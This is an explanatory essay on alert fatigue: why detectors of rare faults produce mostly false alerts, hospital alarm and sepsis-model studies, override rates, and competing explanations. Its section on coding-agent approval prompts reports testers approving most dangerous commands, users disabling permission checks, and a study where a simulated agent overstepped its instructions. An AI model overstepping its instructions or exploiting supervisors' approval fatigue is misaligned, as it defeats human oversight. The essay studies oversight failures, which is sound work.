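# Alert fatigue and the skills, tools, staffing and authority needed to supervise automated systems

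## What does an alert tell a supervisor, and why are so many alerts false?

Many automated systems run while a person watches a dashboard. Software screens network traffic, trades shares, steers taxis and checks drug orders, and it sends the person a message when something looks wrong. An alert is any message that asks somebody to look or act. Alert fatigue is the decline in attention and response to alerts that follows from receiving many of them, most of little value.

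Most of the careful counts of alarms come from hospitals, as does one of the best-known deaths linked to alarm fatigue. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes the case, which the press reported in 2010. A patient at a prestigious medical centre died after several low-heart-rate alarms that nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the US agency that investigated, concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

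Two other problems look similar to alert fatigue. In vigilance decrement, people detect fewer rare events the longer they watch. This happens even when there are few alerts, so cutting the number of alerts does little to help. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output without checking it enough.

### Approving each action, or watching for exceptions

Engineers call it supervisory control when a machine acts and a person, the supervisor, monitors it and intervenes. In another arrangement, the machine only proposes actions, and a person approves each one before it takes effect.

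Suppose an automated system makes 10,000 decisions a day, 10 of them faulty. A supervisor who had to approve every decision in an eight-hour shift would have just under three seconds for each. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue that a person whose job is to approve a predetermined computer decision may provide only "a veneer of human oversight". They accept that approval can work if the system is designed for it and the person can understand the case and exercise judgement quickly enough.

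The alternative is to let the system run and call the supervisor only for exceptions. A detector, which may be a separate program or part of the system, examines every decision and raises an alert on the suspicious ones. Manheim and Homewood class this kind of anomaly detection as passive oversight because people are not continuously involved. They add that such oversight prevents harm only if the person who gets the alert also has some means of intervening.

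### From measurement to message

A detector turns a measurement into a score and sends an alert if the score exceeds a threshold.

*Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues, 2012) describes a program that flags treatment decisions that may be mistakes. It learns from past records how probable each decision is for a patient in a given condition, and scores the actual decision as one minus its probability. If the model gives a patient a 97% chance of receiving heparin, a drug against blood clots, then not giving it scores 0.97. The program scores the decision again using the next day's data and keeps the lower score, so a decision can trigger an alert only if it looks unusual both times. A panel of 15 critical-care experts assessed 222 of the alerts, which concerned patients recovering from heart surgery. Between 25% and 66% were true alerts,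 depending on the type of decision and how unusual it was, and the share was highest among the strongest outliers.

Those results are good by the standards of the field, but at least a third of the alerts are still wrong. The supervisor wants to know whether a decision is an error, but the score only measures how unusual it is, and many alerts are false because plenty of unusual decisions are correct.

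The other steps can also produce false alerts. Drew and colleagues show a measurement error in which rhythmic movement, probably a patient brushing their teeth, looks like a dangerous arrhythmia on six of a heart trace's seven channels. Another of their patients had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, on a ward where the high-heart-rate threshold was 130. That patient's monitor produced 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. It measured the heart rate correctly, but the threshold was wrong for the patient. Manufacturers also deliberately choose settings that trigger easily, according to *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit*. Presumably they would rather be blamed for nuisance alarms than for a monitor that failed to sound for a dying patient.

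So a message such as "possible sepsis" means that a number crossed a line. Whether the patient has sepsis is a separate matter, and four combinations are possible. With a detector that catches 90% of faulty decisions and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, a day in the example looks like this:

| | Detector raises an alert | Detector stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty decision (10) | Hit: 9 | Miss: 1 |
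| Sound decision (9,990) | False alarm: about 200 | Correct silence: about 9,790 |

### Why a good detector produces mostly false alerts

Three quantities determine the numbers in that table. The base rate *b* is the share of all cases that are faulty, here 0.1%. Sensitivity *s* is the share of faulty cases that trigger an alert, here 90%. The false alarm rate *f* is the share of sound cases that trigger one, here 2%.

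The supervisor sees none of these directly. What the supervisor experiences is the positive predictive value, or PPV, the share of alerts that point to a real fault. It follows from the other three by counting. Out of *N* decisions, *bN* are faulty and the detector flags *sbN* of them. The remaining (1 − *b*)*N* are sound and it flags *f*(1 − *b*)*N* of those. Divide the true alerts by all alerts, and *N* cancels:

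$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

The detector in the example correctly classifies 98% of sound decisions and 90% of faulty ones, yet only 9 of its roughly 209 alerts, or about 4%, are true. This is because sound decisions far outnumber faulty ones. Wrongly flagging 2% of the 9,990 sound decisions produces about 200 false alerts, while catching 90% of the ten faulty ones produces only 9 true alerts. People often confuse the detector's accuracy with the share of its alerts that are true.

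An alert that is wrong about 96% of the time can still be useful. Before the alert, the chance that a particular decision was faulty was 1 in 1,000, and after it, the chance is about 1 in 23. The alert has narrowed the search more than fortyfold, but the supervisor who opens it will still nearly always find nothing.

By the same formula, any large improvement in PPV has to come from a lower false alarm rate. Perfect sensitivity would add one true alert a day and raise the PPV only from 4.3% to 4.8%. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.4%, with sensitivity still at 90%, would leave 9 true alerts and about 40 false ones, a PPV of about 18%. For half of all alerts to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, or nine false alerts among almost ten thousand sound decisions.

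Reducing faults in the automated system can increase the share of its alerts that are false. If engineers halve the faults from ten a day to five and leave the detector alone, the system is safer, but the PPV drops to about 2%.

The same formula applies when a supervisor must approve every action. Prompting for every action is equivalent to using a detector with a sensitivity of 100% and a false alarm rate of 100%, so the PPV equals the base rate, here one real fault per thousand prompts.

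### What a higher threshold costs

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but makes the detector miss more faults. How many more it misses depends on how much the scores of faulty and sound decisions overlap. If each group's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, the detector in the example could operate at settings including those below.

| False alarm rate | Sensitivity | False alerts a day | Faults missed a day | PPV |
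|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 999 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 2% | 90% | 200 | 1 | 4% |
| 0.4% | 75% | 40 | 2.5 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 10 | 4 | 37% |

Moving from the second setting to the third spares the supervisor 160 false alerts a day but misses one or two more faults. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a fault does and on what the supervisor was doing with the 200 alerts. A supervisor who ignored most of them may lose nothing. The PPV at the third setting is 16%, not the 18% calculated earlier, because that calculation held sensitivity at 90%. Keeping sensitivity there while cutting false alarms fivefold would take a better detector, since changing the threshold to reduce false alarms also lowers sensitivity.

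*Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis* reports a 15-month test of a detector in a hospital emergency department. Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. The detector ranked patients very well, with an area under the curve of 0.953. This is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above one without it, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the threshold the researchers had selected beforehand, it detected 76.4% of patients with the condition and gave false alarms for 4.7% of those without it, but only 5.8% of its alerts were real. The published figures imply that roughly 0.4% of the patients had the condition, which is the main reason so few alerts were real. A lower threshold raised the share of cases detected to 80.1%, but also raised the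 typical number of false alerts from 9.6 to 12 a day. A simpler rule based on standard signs of inflammation gave less than one false alert a day, and 17.2% of its alerts were real, but it missed nearly four in five patients with the condition.

Most supervisors have more than one detector. Suppose the example has five, each looking for a different type of fault that accounts for two of the day's ten, and each with the same 90% sensitivity and 2% false alarm rate. True alerts still total nine, but false alerts rise to about 1,000. Fewer than 1% of all alerts are then real, even though each team that adds a detector can correctly say that its own false alarm rate is low.

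Bridi, Louro and Silva (2014), in *Clinical Alarms in intensive care*, counted 426 alarms in 40 hours of observation in a coronary unit. Patient monitors produced 227 of them, and infusion pumps, dialysis pumps, ventilators and heart-assist balloons produced the other 199. Almost half the alarms would have remained even if the monitors had been perfect. One nurse often looks after several patients, each with such a set of devices, and *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* points out that alarms from different patients can coincide.

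### False-alert rates in practice

To measure a false-alert rate, someone has to establish independently which alerts were real. Drew and colleagues did this on a large scale. They recorded every monitor alarm for all 461 adults treated in five San Francisco intensive-care units during March 2013. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms, most of them silent text messages. Of these, 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day, about one every eight minutes.

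Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms of six arrhythmia types, using all seven heart-trace channels and, where available, blood pressure and oxygen readings. In a test on 300 alarms, pairs of them agreed 95% of the time. They found 88.8% of the alarms false. The share varied a great deal by type, from 32.3% for ventricular fibrillation, a lethal rhythm, to 96.7% for one kind of slow heartbeat. (The paper labels these shares "false positive rate". They are shares of alarms, not of sound cases, so in the terms above they are one minus the PPV.)

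A single patient, whose weak signal in most channels caused monitor errors, produced 5,725 of the 12,671 alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the others must have been false too, so this patient only partly explains the high share of false alarms. The study's greater limitation is its scope, since it covered only six alarm types on one make of monitor in one hospital. Nobody checked the other two and a half million alarms, and the study did not set out to count the arrhythmias that the monitors missed.

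A true alarm may still require no action. The nurse scientists confirmed 502 of 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that can kill. One patient's implanted device had already dealt with 334 of those. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening, and they occurred in six patients. Writers on the subject often count false alarms together with true alarms that require no action. *Impact of Alarm Fatigue on the Work of Nurses*, for instance, gives the familiar range of 85% to 99% for alarms that are "false or clinically insignificant".

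Epic Systems, a large American supplier of hospital record software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model caught a third of the cases. *Physiological Data Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care* reports the same figure and an area under the curve of 0.63. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports that the model raised an alert on nearly one patient in five, and that 12% of those patients went on to have sepsis. Staff who evaluated patients only at the first alert would have had to evaluate eight patients to find one case.

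Epic had reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83. Epic and the validation team disagreed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, though Karandeep Singh, who worked on the validation, did not call the company's analysis wrong. Epic had relied on billing records and dated onset from when clinicians intervened, so its model learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Later work supported this concern, finding that the model did no better than chance on data from before any test or treatment, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024).

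These results are for a model that Epic replaced in 2022, although more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the successor on 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. It outperformed the old model on every measure at every site. To make the results comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60% of cases.

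| Health system | Base rate | False alarm rate | PPV per visit | PPV per score (sepsis within 4 hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 17% | 13% | 2% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 12% | 26% | 2% |
| Emory | 3.5% | 6% | 25% | 4% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 4% | 20% | 2% |

The model's false alarm rate at MetroHealth was a third of Oregon's, but a smaller share of its alerts were real (a lower PPV) because sepsis was much rarer there. A hospital therefore learns little about its own PPV from another hospital's.

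The last two columns differ because the researchers counted alerts in two ways. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes. Per visit, an alert counts as true if the patient develops sepsis at any later point in the stay. Per score, every score over the threshold counts separately, and sepsis has to follow within four hours. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, made the same comparison on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, with an eight-hour window. Their preprint reports a PPV of 14.5% per patient, or six false alerts for each true one, and about 4% per prediction, or 24 false for each true one. They argue that the per-patient method makes a model look better than it is, partly because it leaves out false alerts that came too early in patients who later developed sepsis.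 The per-prediction figure is closer to what a nurse would face if every high score produced a message. In practice, hospitals often silence repeat alerts for some hours, which reduces the number of messages but doesn't make any of them more accurate.

The two studies have different weaknesses. In the four-system study the alerts were live, so they may have prompted the tests and antibiotics that the researchers used to define sepsis, which would make the model look better than it is. The Boston study avoided that problem by running the model silently, but its hospitals had not tuned the model to their own patients, whereas all four systems in the larger study had. The studies still found similar PPVs, which is some reason to believe both.

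Override rates, the share of alerts that people dismiss without doing what the alert recommends, are much easier to collect than false-alert rates, but they are a poor substitute. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts from one Alabama hospital in 2023 and found that prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Many of these alerts do look false, since in 70% of cases the patient had already received the drug, and in 52% had received it after the allergy was recorded. The records held no such evidence for the other 30%, yet prescribers overrode those alerts at almost the same rate. Some of those overrides may have been mistakes, because a tired or hurried person can dismiss a true alert.

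Figures for computer security teams are weaker still. Conklin, Gao and North (2026), in *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, repeat numbers that the security company Vectra AI published in 2023: 4,484 alerts a day per team, 67% of which the team could not deal with, and 83% false. Vectra AI sells products meant to fix the problem, and the 83% is what the teams reported. No panel reviewed a sample of alerts to decide which were real, as the nurse scientists did in San Francisco. The figure may well be about right, given what the base-rate arithmetic predicts for any rare event, but it should not carry much weight in a decision about staffing or software.

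### From an alert to a stopped fault

A true alert is also only the start. A fault does no harm if the detector catches it, the supervisor notices the alert, judges it correctly and acts in time, and the stop then works. Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that all five succeed is the product of their conditional probabilities. Purely for illustration, give detection 0.9, noticing, judging and timely action 0.8 each, and the stop itself 0.95:

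$$0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.95 \approx 0.44$$

No single step has an alarming failure rate, but between five and six of the ten faults each day get through. A perfect detector would raise the share of faults stopped to only 49%. Improving the success rate of each of the three human steps from 0.8 to 0.9 would raise it to 62%.

The links also affect one another. Suppose the system's owner lowers the threshold to the most sensitive setting in the earlier table. The detector now catches 98% of faults and sends about 1,000 false alerts a day. If the supervisor then notices 60% of the true alerts instead of 80%, the share of faults stopped falls from 44% to 36%.

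## Why do people respond less as alerts multiply?

The last calculation assumed that a supervisor who gets 1,000 false alerts a day notices fewer of the true ones. Researchers broadly accept that this happens but disagree about why, and the right remedy depends on the cause. For example, a new alert sound doesn't help a supervisor who has no time to check the alerts.

### Four explanations

In habituation, a response fades because the signal keeps repeating. People who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. A supervisor could stop noticing a familiar alert in the same way, even if it is always accurate, and might notice it again if it looked or sounded different.

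A supervisor who has opened many false alerts from a detector expects the next one to be false too. This learned distrust is called the cry-wolf effect. Changing the colour of the alerts won't help for long, because the supervisor distrusts the detector that produces them.

Even an attentive supervisor who trusts the system will miss alerts if there are too many to check. The detector in the running example sends about 209 alerts a day. If each takes three minutes to check, the supervisor needs about ten and a half hours, so an eight-hour shift leaves 49 alerts unopened. If those 49 are a random selection, they include about two of the day's nine true alerts. Alerts that arrive in bursts are even harder to handle. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites a 1972 finding that a skilled operator faced with seven simultaneous alarms never seemed to use more than four of them,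 and often used only one.

The fourth explanation is that people neglect alerts for good reason. Checking an alert costs something, and usually there is nothing to find. Let *p* be the positive predictive value (the share of alerts that are real), *B* the harm that a supervisor prevents by acting on a real alert, and *C* the cost of checking any alert. Checking pays when

$$pB > C$$

With *p* at 4.3%, as in the example, a check is worthwhile only if the fault would be at least 23 times as bad as the burden of checking. A dangerous drug dose easily meets that condition, but a failure to record a patient's asthma type for a clinic's reporting target may not.

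| Explanation | Response falls with | Response should recover when |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation | Repetition of the same signal, true or false | The signal changes |
| Learned distrust | The share of past alerts that were false | The detector improves and people have had time to find out |
| Overload | The amount of work arriving at once | The work eases |
| Reasonable neglect | Rare faults, costly checks, mild harm | Checks become cheaper or more alerts are real |

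All four explanations can apply to the same person on the same day. False alerts contribute to all of them, because they add repetitions, worsen the detector's record, take up time and lower *p*. It is therefore seldom possible to tell the explanations apart using records from real workplaces. *Physicians' Perceptions on the usefulness of contextual information* quotes a definition that attributes alert fatigue to "alerts consuming too much time and mental energy", which makes the overload explanation true by definition.

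### Matching the response to the detector's record

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested the cry-wolf effect in a laboratory. Students worked on computer tasks while alarms interrupted them, and 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% responded to all the alarms or to none. The urgency of the alarm and the difficulty of the computer task had modest effects on response rates.

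Matching feels sensible but is usually a poor strategy. Suppose the alarms look alike and a person responds to a share *r* of them. The average gain per alarm is

$$r\,(pB - C)$$

This is a straight line in *r*, so the best choice is always at one end. If checking pays, the person should check every alarm, and if it doesn't, none. Someone who matches at 25% attends to only a quarter of the real alarms, and three-quarters of the responses still go to false ones. A supervisor who matched in the running example would open about nine of the 209 alerts and on most days would find no real fault at all. (That is an extrapolation, because the least reliable alarms in the experiment were right far more often than 4% of the time.)

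Most of the students were not in the all-or-none group, although most should have been if they were neglecting alarms by calculation. The experiment therefore supports learned distrust over reasonable neglect, at least for alarms that people can't tell apart. At work, people can often tell them apart, and a nurse who knows that a patient is brushing their teeth has a reason to ignore the alarm that the brushing triggers.

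In later experiments, people ignored far fewer alarms when they could check whether each one was valid. This held even when checking took more effort, though how much other work they had also mattered. Distrust can therefore lead people to check the underlying data before responding, rather than ignore the alarm, which is what a designer would want.

Outside the laboratory, people can also disable the alarm. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors on hospital wards. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. Some staff ignored alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. In some hospitals, people disabled the alarms because earlier experience had worn out the nurses.

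### Compliance and reliance

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warning systems, distinguished two ways of trusting an alarm. Compliance is acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance is carrying on with other work when it is silent.

False alarms and misses damage different kinds of trust because a false alarm happens when the alarm sounds and a miss happens when it is silent. After false alarms, people learn that the sound means little, and they respond later or not at all. People who learn of misses stop assuming that silence means all is well and start checking the raw data themselves, which takes attention from their other tasks.

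In the running example, the supervisor sees about 200 false alerts a day and learns within minutes that they are false. The detector also misses one fault a day, which the supervisor may not discover for weeks, if ever. Compliance therefore falls quickly, while reliance can stay high even when it is unwarranted. Raising the threshold to cut false alerts to ten a day would improve compliance, but the detector would then miss four faults a day, and the supervisor would see nothing on the dashboard to suggest relying on it less.

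The two kinds of trust are not fully independent. Constant false alarms can also make people worse at the rest of their work by dividing their attention. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with junior doctors in Australia, some of whom had become suspicious of alerts in general after seeing many irrelevant ones. Another said the alerts were so ineffective that doctors didn't rely on them and so felt no fatigue, in which case the hospital gains nothing from the alerts.

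### Long watches and rare faults

Attention can fail even when alerts are few. During the Second World War, radar operators on anti-submarine patrols missed more signals as their watches went on, and the psychologist Norman Mackworth reproduced the problem in a laboratory. For two hours, his subjects watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed more double steps after the first half-hour, although the signals stayed equally visible and there had been no false alarms to make the subjects distrustful. This decline, called the vigilance decrement, is a problem wherever a supervisor simply watches a screen in case the detector misses something.

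People also miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare, because they give up each search sooner when they seldom find anything. In a 2005 study by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner, people searched cluttered pictures for a target, much as a baggage screener does. They missed a far larger share of targets when one picture in a hundred contained one than when half did.

When a supervisor opens an alert, the chance that there is something to find is the positive predictive value, about 4% in the running example. If the supervisor has to approve every decision, the chance is 0.1%. False alerts can therefore do damage even when the supervisor opens every one, because a person who has just looked at twenty sound decisions may glance at the twenty-first and approve it too. It is hard to say how large this effect would be, because laboratory subjects lose little by missing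 a target, and they are spotting objects in pictures rather than judging treatment decisions.

### How to read an override rate

Prescribing software records how doctors respond to each alert. A 2006 systematic review found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug alerts. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found almost the same range, 46% to 96%. Later figures are near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that doctors overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts in two Saudi hospitals, where the inpatient wards generated 323 alerts for every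 100 drugs that doctors ordered.

These override rates don't necessarily show negligence, because dismissing a false alert is correct. In the running example, a perfect supervisor would dismiss all 200 false alerts and act on all nine true ones, for an override rate of about 96%. Because so few alerts are real, a supervisor who dismissed everything unread would have a rate only about four percentage points higher.

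Poly and colleagues report that reviewers judged between 29% and 100% of alert overrides appropriate, depending on the study. The type of alert accounts for some of that spread. The share ranged from 63% to 100% for drug allergy alerts and from zero to more than 80% for drug interaction alerts.

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, by Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), examined 496 overrides of drug-interaction alerts, eight from each of the 62 primary-care prescribers with the highest override rates at practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. The researchers judged 68% of the overrides appropriate, but the other 158 left patients at risk of conditions such as heart damage and sharp falls in blood pressure. The share of appropriate overrides would presumably have been higher if the software had not already screened out many unimportant warnings.

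Reviewers can also be too generous. The most common reason doctors gave for overriding an alert was that they would monitor the patient. Reviewers often accepted this reason, but Poly and colleagues note that nobody confirmed the monitoring took place.

Inappropriate overrides are associated with harm. In one study from that review, Wong, Amato and colleagues (2018) followed overridden alerts in intensive care and counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. Reasonable neglect can therefore explain many overrides, but not all of them.

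### Workload against repetition in New York clinics

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared two explanations using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary-care clinics in and around New York. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders for things like vaccinations and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts.

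If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. The researchers used repeats, meaning alerts the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year, as a measure of uninformative alerts, because 1.6 million alerts were too many to read and judge individually. If desensitisation (their term for habituation) was the cause, clinicians should respond well to a new reminder at first and less well over the following months.

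Each additional reminder per appointment was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so a clinician who averaged two more per appointment than a colleague would accept about half as large a share of them (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Each five-point rise in the percentage of reminders that were repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients a clinician saw and the number of appointments they held made no detectable difference to the acceptance rate.

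The test did not find desensitisation. Only six new reminders had run long enough and reached enough clinicians to follow. Acceptance peaked early and then fell for just one of them, a reminder about flu vaccination for older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

The study gives stronger evidence against busyness as an explanation than against habituation. Six reminders is a small sample, and these clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year already. They may have grown used to the format long before, so a new reminder may have seemed familiar from its first day. Ancker and colleagues also cite an experiment by Embi and Leonard (2012) in which doctors' response to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

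The results also fit explanations besides overload. Patients who trigger many reminders are often complicated cases, and a doctor with fifteen minutes may sensibly leave the cholesterol test for the next visit. Repeated reminders could put clinicians off because they waste time, are familiar, or have led clinicians to conclude that the software is out of date. Clinicians who overrode a reminder the first time overrode its repeats 88% of the time, while those who had accepted it overrode 52% of the repeats. Those who kept overriding may have acted out of habit or made a considered decision that still applied. Clinicians who received more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, contrary to a simple theory of overload.

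The drug alerts themselves revealed little. Doctors accepted 0.2% of them and nurse practitioners 0.9%, so acceptance had almost no room to fall further.

Other findings on the effect of alert volume conflict. The 2006 review found no relation across studies between the number of alerts and the percentage overridden. But Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which Baseman and colleagues sent public-health messages to health professionals at different rates. Each additional message per week cut the odds that a recipient remembered the content by 41%. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after irrelevant drug-interaction alerts were removed. Pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but the rate could also have fallen without any change in their behaviour. For example, if the hospital had removed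 half of all its alerts, and pharmacists had been overriding every one of those, the rate would have dropped from 93% to 86%.

### What junior doctors describe

Logs record clicks but not what the person was thinking, so Newton and colleagues interviewed 20 junior doctors from ten Australian hospitals. The doctors described three ways alerts failed. Sometimes they didn't notice the alert, sometimes they recognised it from its title or layout and dismissed it without reading the rest, and sometimes they read it but found it so unclear or laborious that it wore them out.

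Only the last of these consistently felt like fatigue. Doctors who cleared familiar alerts in a second often thought they were being efficient, and they may have been right, but recognizing alerts by their layout fails when two look alike, as one doctor said allergy and interaction warnings often did. Some doctors struggled with an alert at first and later dismissed it on sight to save effort. A fast override can therefore come from skill or exhaustion, and both look the same in the log.

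The interviews offer some support for each of the four explanations. One doctor said that repetition had a "boy who cried wolf" effect. Another thought colour made no difference once an alert had appeared twenty times in a day. A third normally coped well and felt fatigued only in waves, when tasks piled up. The number of alerts alone seldom bothered the doctors, but they complained about alerts that were repetitive or irrelevant, or that arrived several at a time, which agrees with the New York results. Some doctors became careful again after making a mistake, then slid back into clicking through alerts.

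The interviews also revealed influences that theories of individual attention don't cover. New doctors watched their colleagues click alerts away and learned to do the same. Doctors saw an alert sent to a whole team as somebody else's job. Those entering a prescription on a senior's instructions clicked through the warnings because the decision wasn't theirs. Where doctors carried personal legal responsibility, as with the drugs a patient takes home, they welcomed even alerts they often disregarded.

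Newton and colleagues did not observe the doctors at work or examine their logs, and people can't reliably report alerts they never noticed. Twenty volunteers are also not enough to establish how common these problems are.

### Approval prompts for coding agents

Many coding agents, which are AI programs that write software and run commands on a developer's computer, ask permission before they act. Such approval prompts are a kind of alert. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer these prompts. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent and one of the most widely used.

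Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what they thought was a coding study. They knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. Anthropic then tested its classifier, an automated check that can approve or block actions in place of the user, on the same commands.

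The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic gives enough figures to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

People would have added little as a second check. Testers stopped six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or about 5%, which is lower than their overall rate. Those commands may have been harder for people to catch too.

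Testers also got worse over the session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. But testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even at the start, so the decline during the session accounts for a small part of the failure. They may have been used to approving prompts in other software, not understood the commands, or not cared.

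The testers had little reason to care, because they knew it was a study and worked in an artificial environment with none of their own code or data at risk. Anthropic sells the product and published the results to justify making automatic checking the default. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic does not say whether it randomised when that command appeared. If it didn't, the fall from 17% to 5% could partly reflect a late group with more people who rush through prompts. The comparison with the classifier also omits how many harmless commands each side blocked, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

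The company's data from real use avoid the artificial setting. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Like a high override rate, the 97% proves little by itself, because most commands are harmless. If one in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect user would approve 99.9%. The contrast with plans is more informative. Users are evidently willing to refuse the agent something, so general deference to it can't explain the approvals. But plans differ from prompts in several ways. They are usually rarer and easier to understand, and a user may reject one because of a preference about the work rather than any danger.

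Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see, much as hospital staff disabled alarms. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some commands run without approval, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automatic checking. However, users had chosen their own mode, and people who prefer manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

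Researchers outside the company have found similar behaviour. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. How closely the practitioners examined a request depended on their trust in the agent, the importance of the task, the time pressure and the possible consequences. The paper warns designers not to treat repeated approvals as a settled preference, since they may reflect fatigue. It also describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In most cases where the agent overstepped its instructions, a person had explicitly approved the action.

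### Which explanations the evidence favours

The evidence best supports the conclusion that people respond less when alerts are usually worthless and when several arrive together. The laboratory work on false alarms, the New York records and the Australian interviews all support the first point, and the records and interviews also support the second. A busy day alone seems to matter less, but the New York clinics measured busyness only by counting patients and appointments, which is a poor measure of the pressure in a particular hour.

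The case for habituation is weaker, because Embi and Leonard found that responses declined over time and Ancker and colleagues didn't. The drop during Anthropic's sessions can't settle the question, because habituation is only one possible explanation. A tester who has seen 50 harmless prompts may have stopped noticing them, may have concluded that the prompts are always harmless, or may want to finish the session.

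Learned distrust and reasonable neglect are the hardest pair to tell apart in the field, because under both, people respond less when a smaller share of alerts is real. They differ in whether people still act on the real ones. The Alabama prescribers described earlier overrode allergy alerts at almost the same rate whether or not the records held evidence that the patient tolerated the drug, which suggests that many weren't weighing each alert. The prescribers at the Harvard practices who overrode alerts heavily were right more often than not, but a prescriber who overrode every alert without reading it would also be right whenever the alert was worthless.

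A clean test would hold the number of alerts constant while varying how many were true, and change their appearance halfway through. Even then, the results might not apply to other workplaces. Xie, Liu and He (2026), in *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, argue that software alerts and bedside alarms need separate treatment even within a hospital, because they come from different sources and call for different actions. Approval prompts differ even more from either kind of alert.

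Removing false alerts should help under all four explanations, provided that the true ones stay. Some other remedies depend more on the cause. Redesigning an alert's appearance helps if the problem is habituation, and adding staff helps if it is overload.

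## How can alerts be reduced without losing the ones that matter?

Engineers at refineries, chemical plants and power stations have struggled with excess alarms for decades and have written detailed rules for removing them. When each alarm in a control room needed its own lamp, wiring and space on a panel, engineers added alarms sparingly. In the 1980s, software let them create an alarm by typing in a value, and soon almost every measurement had one.

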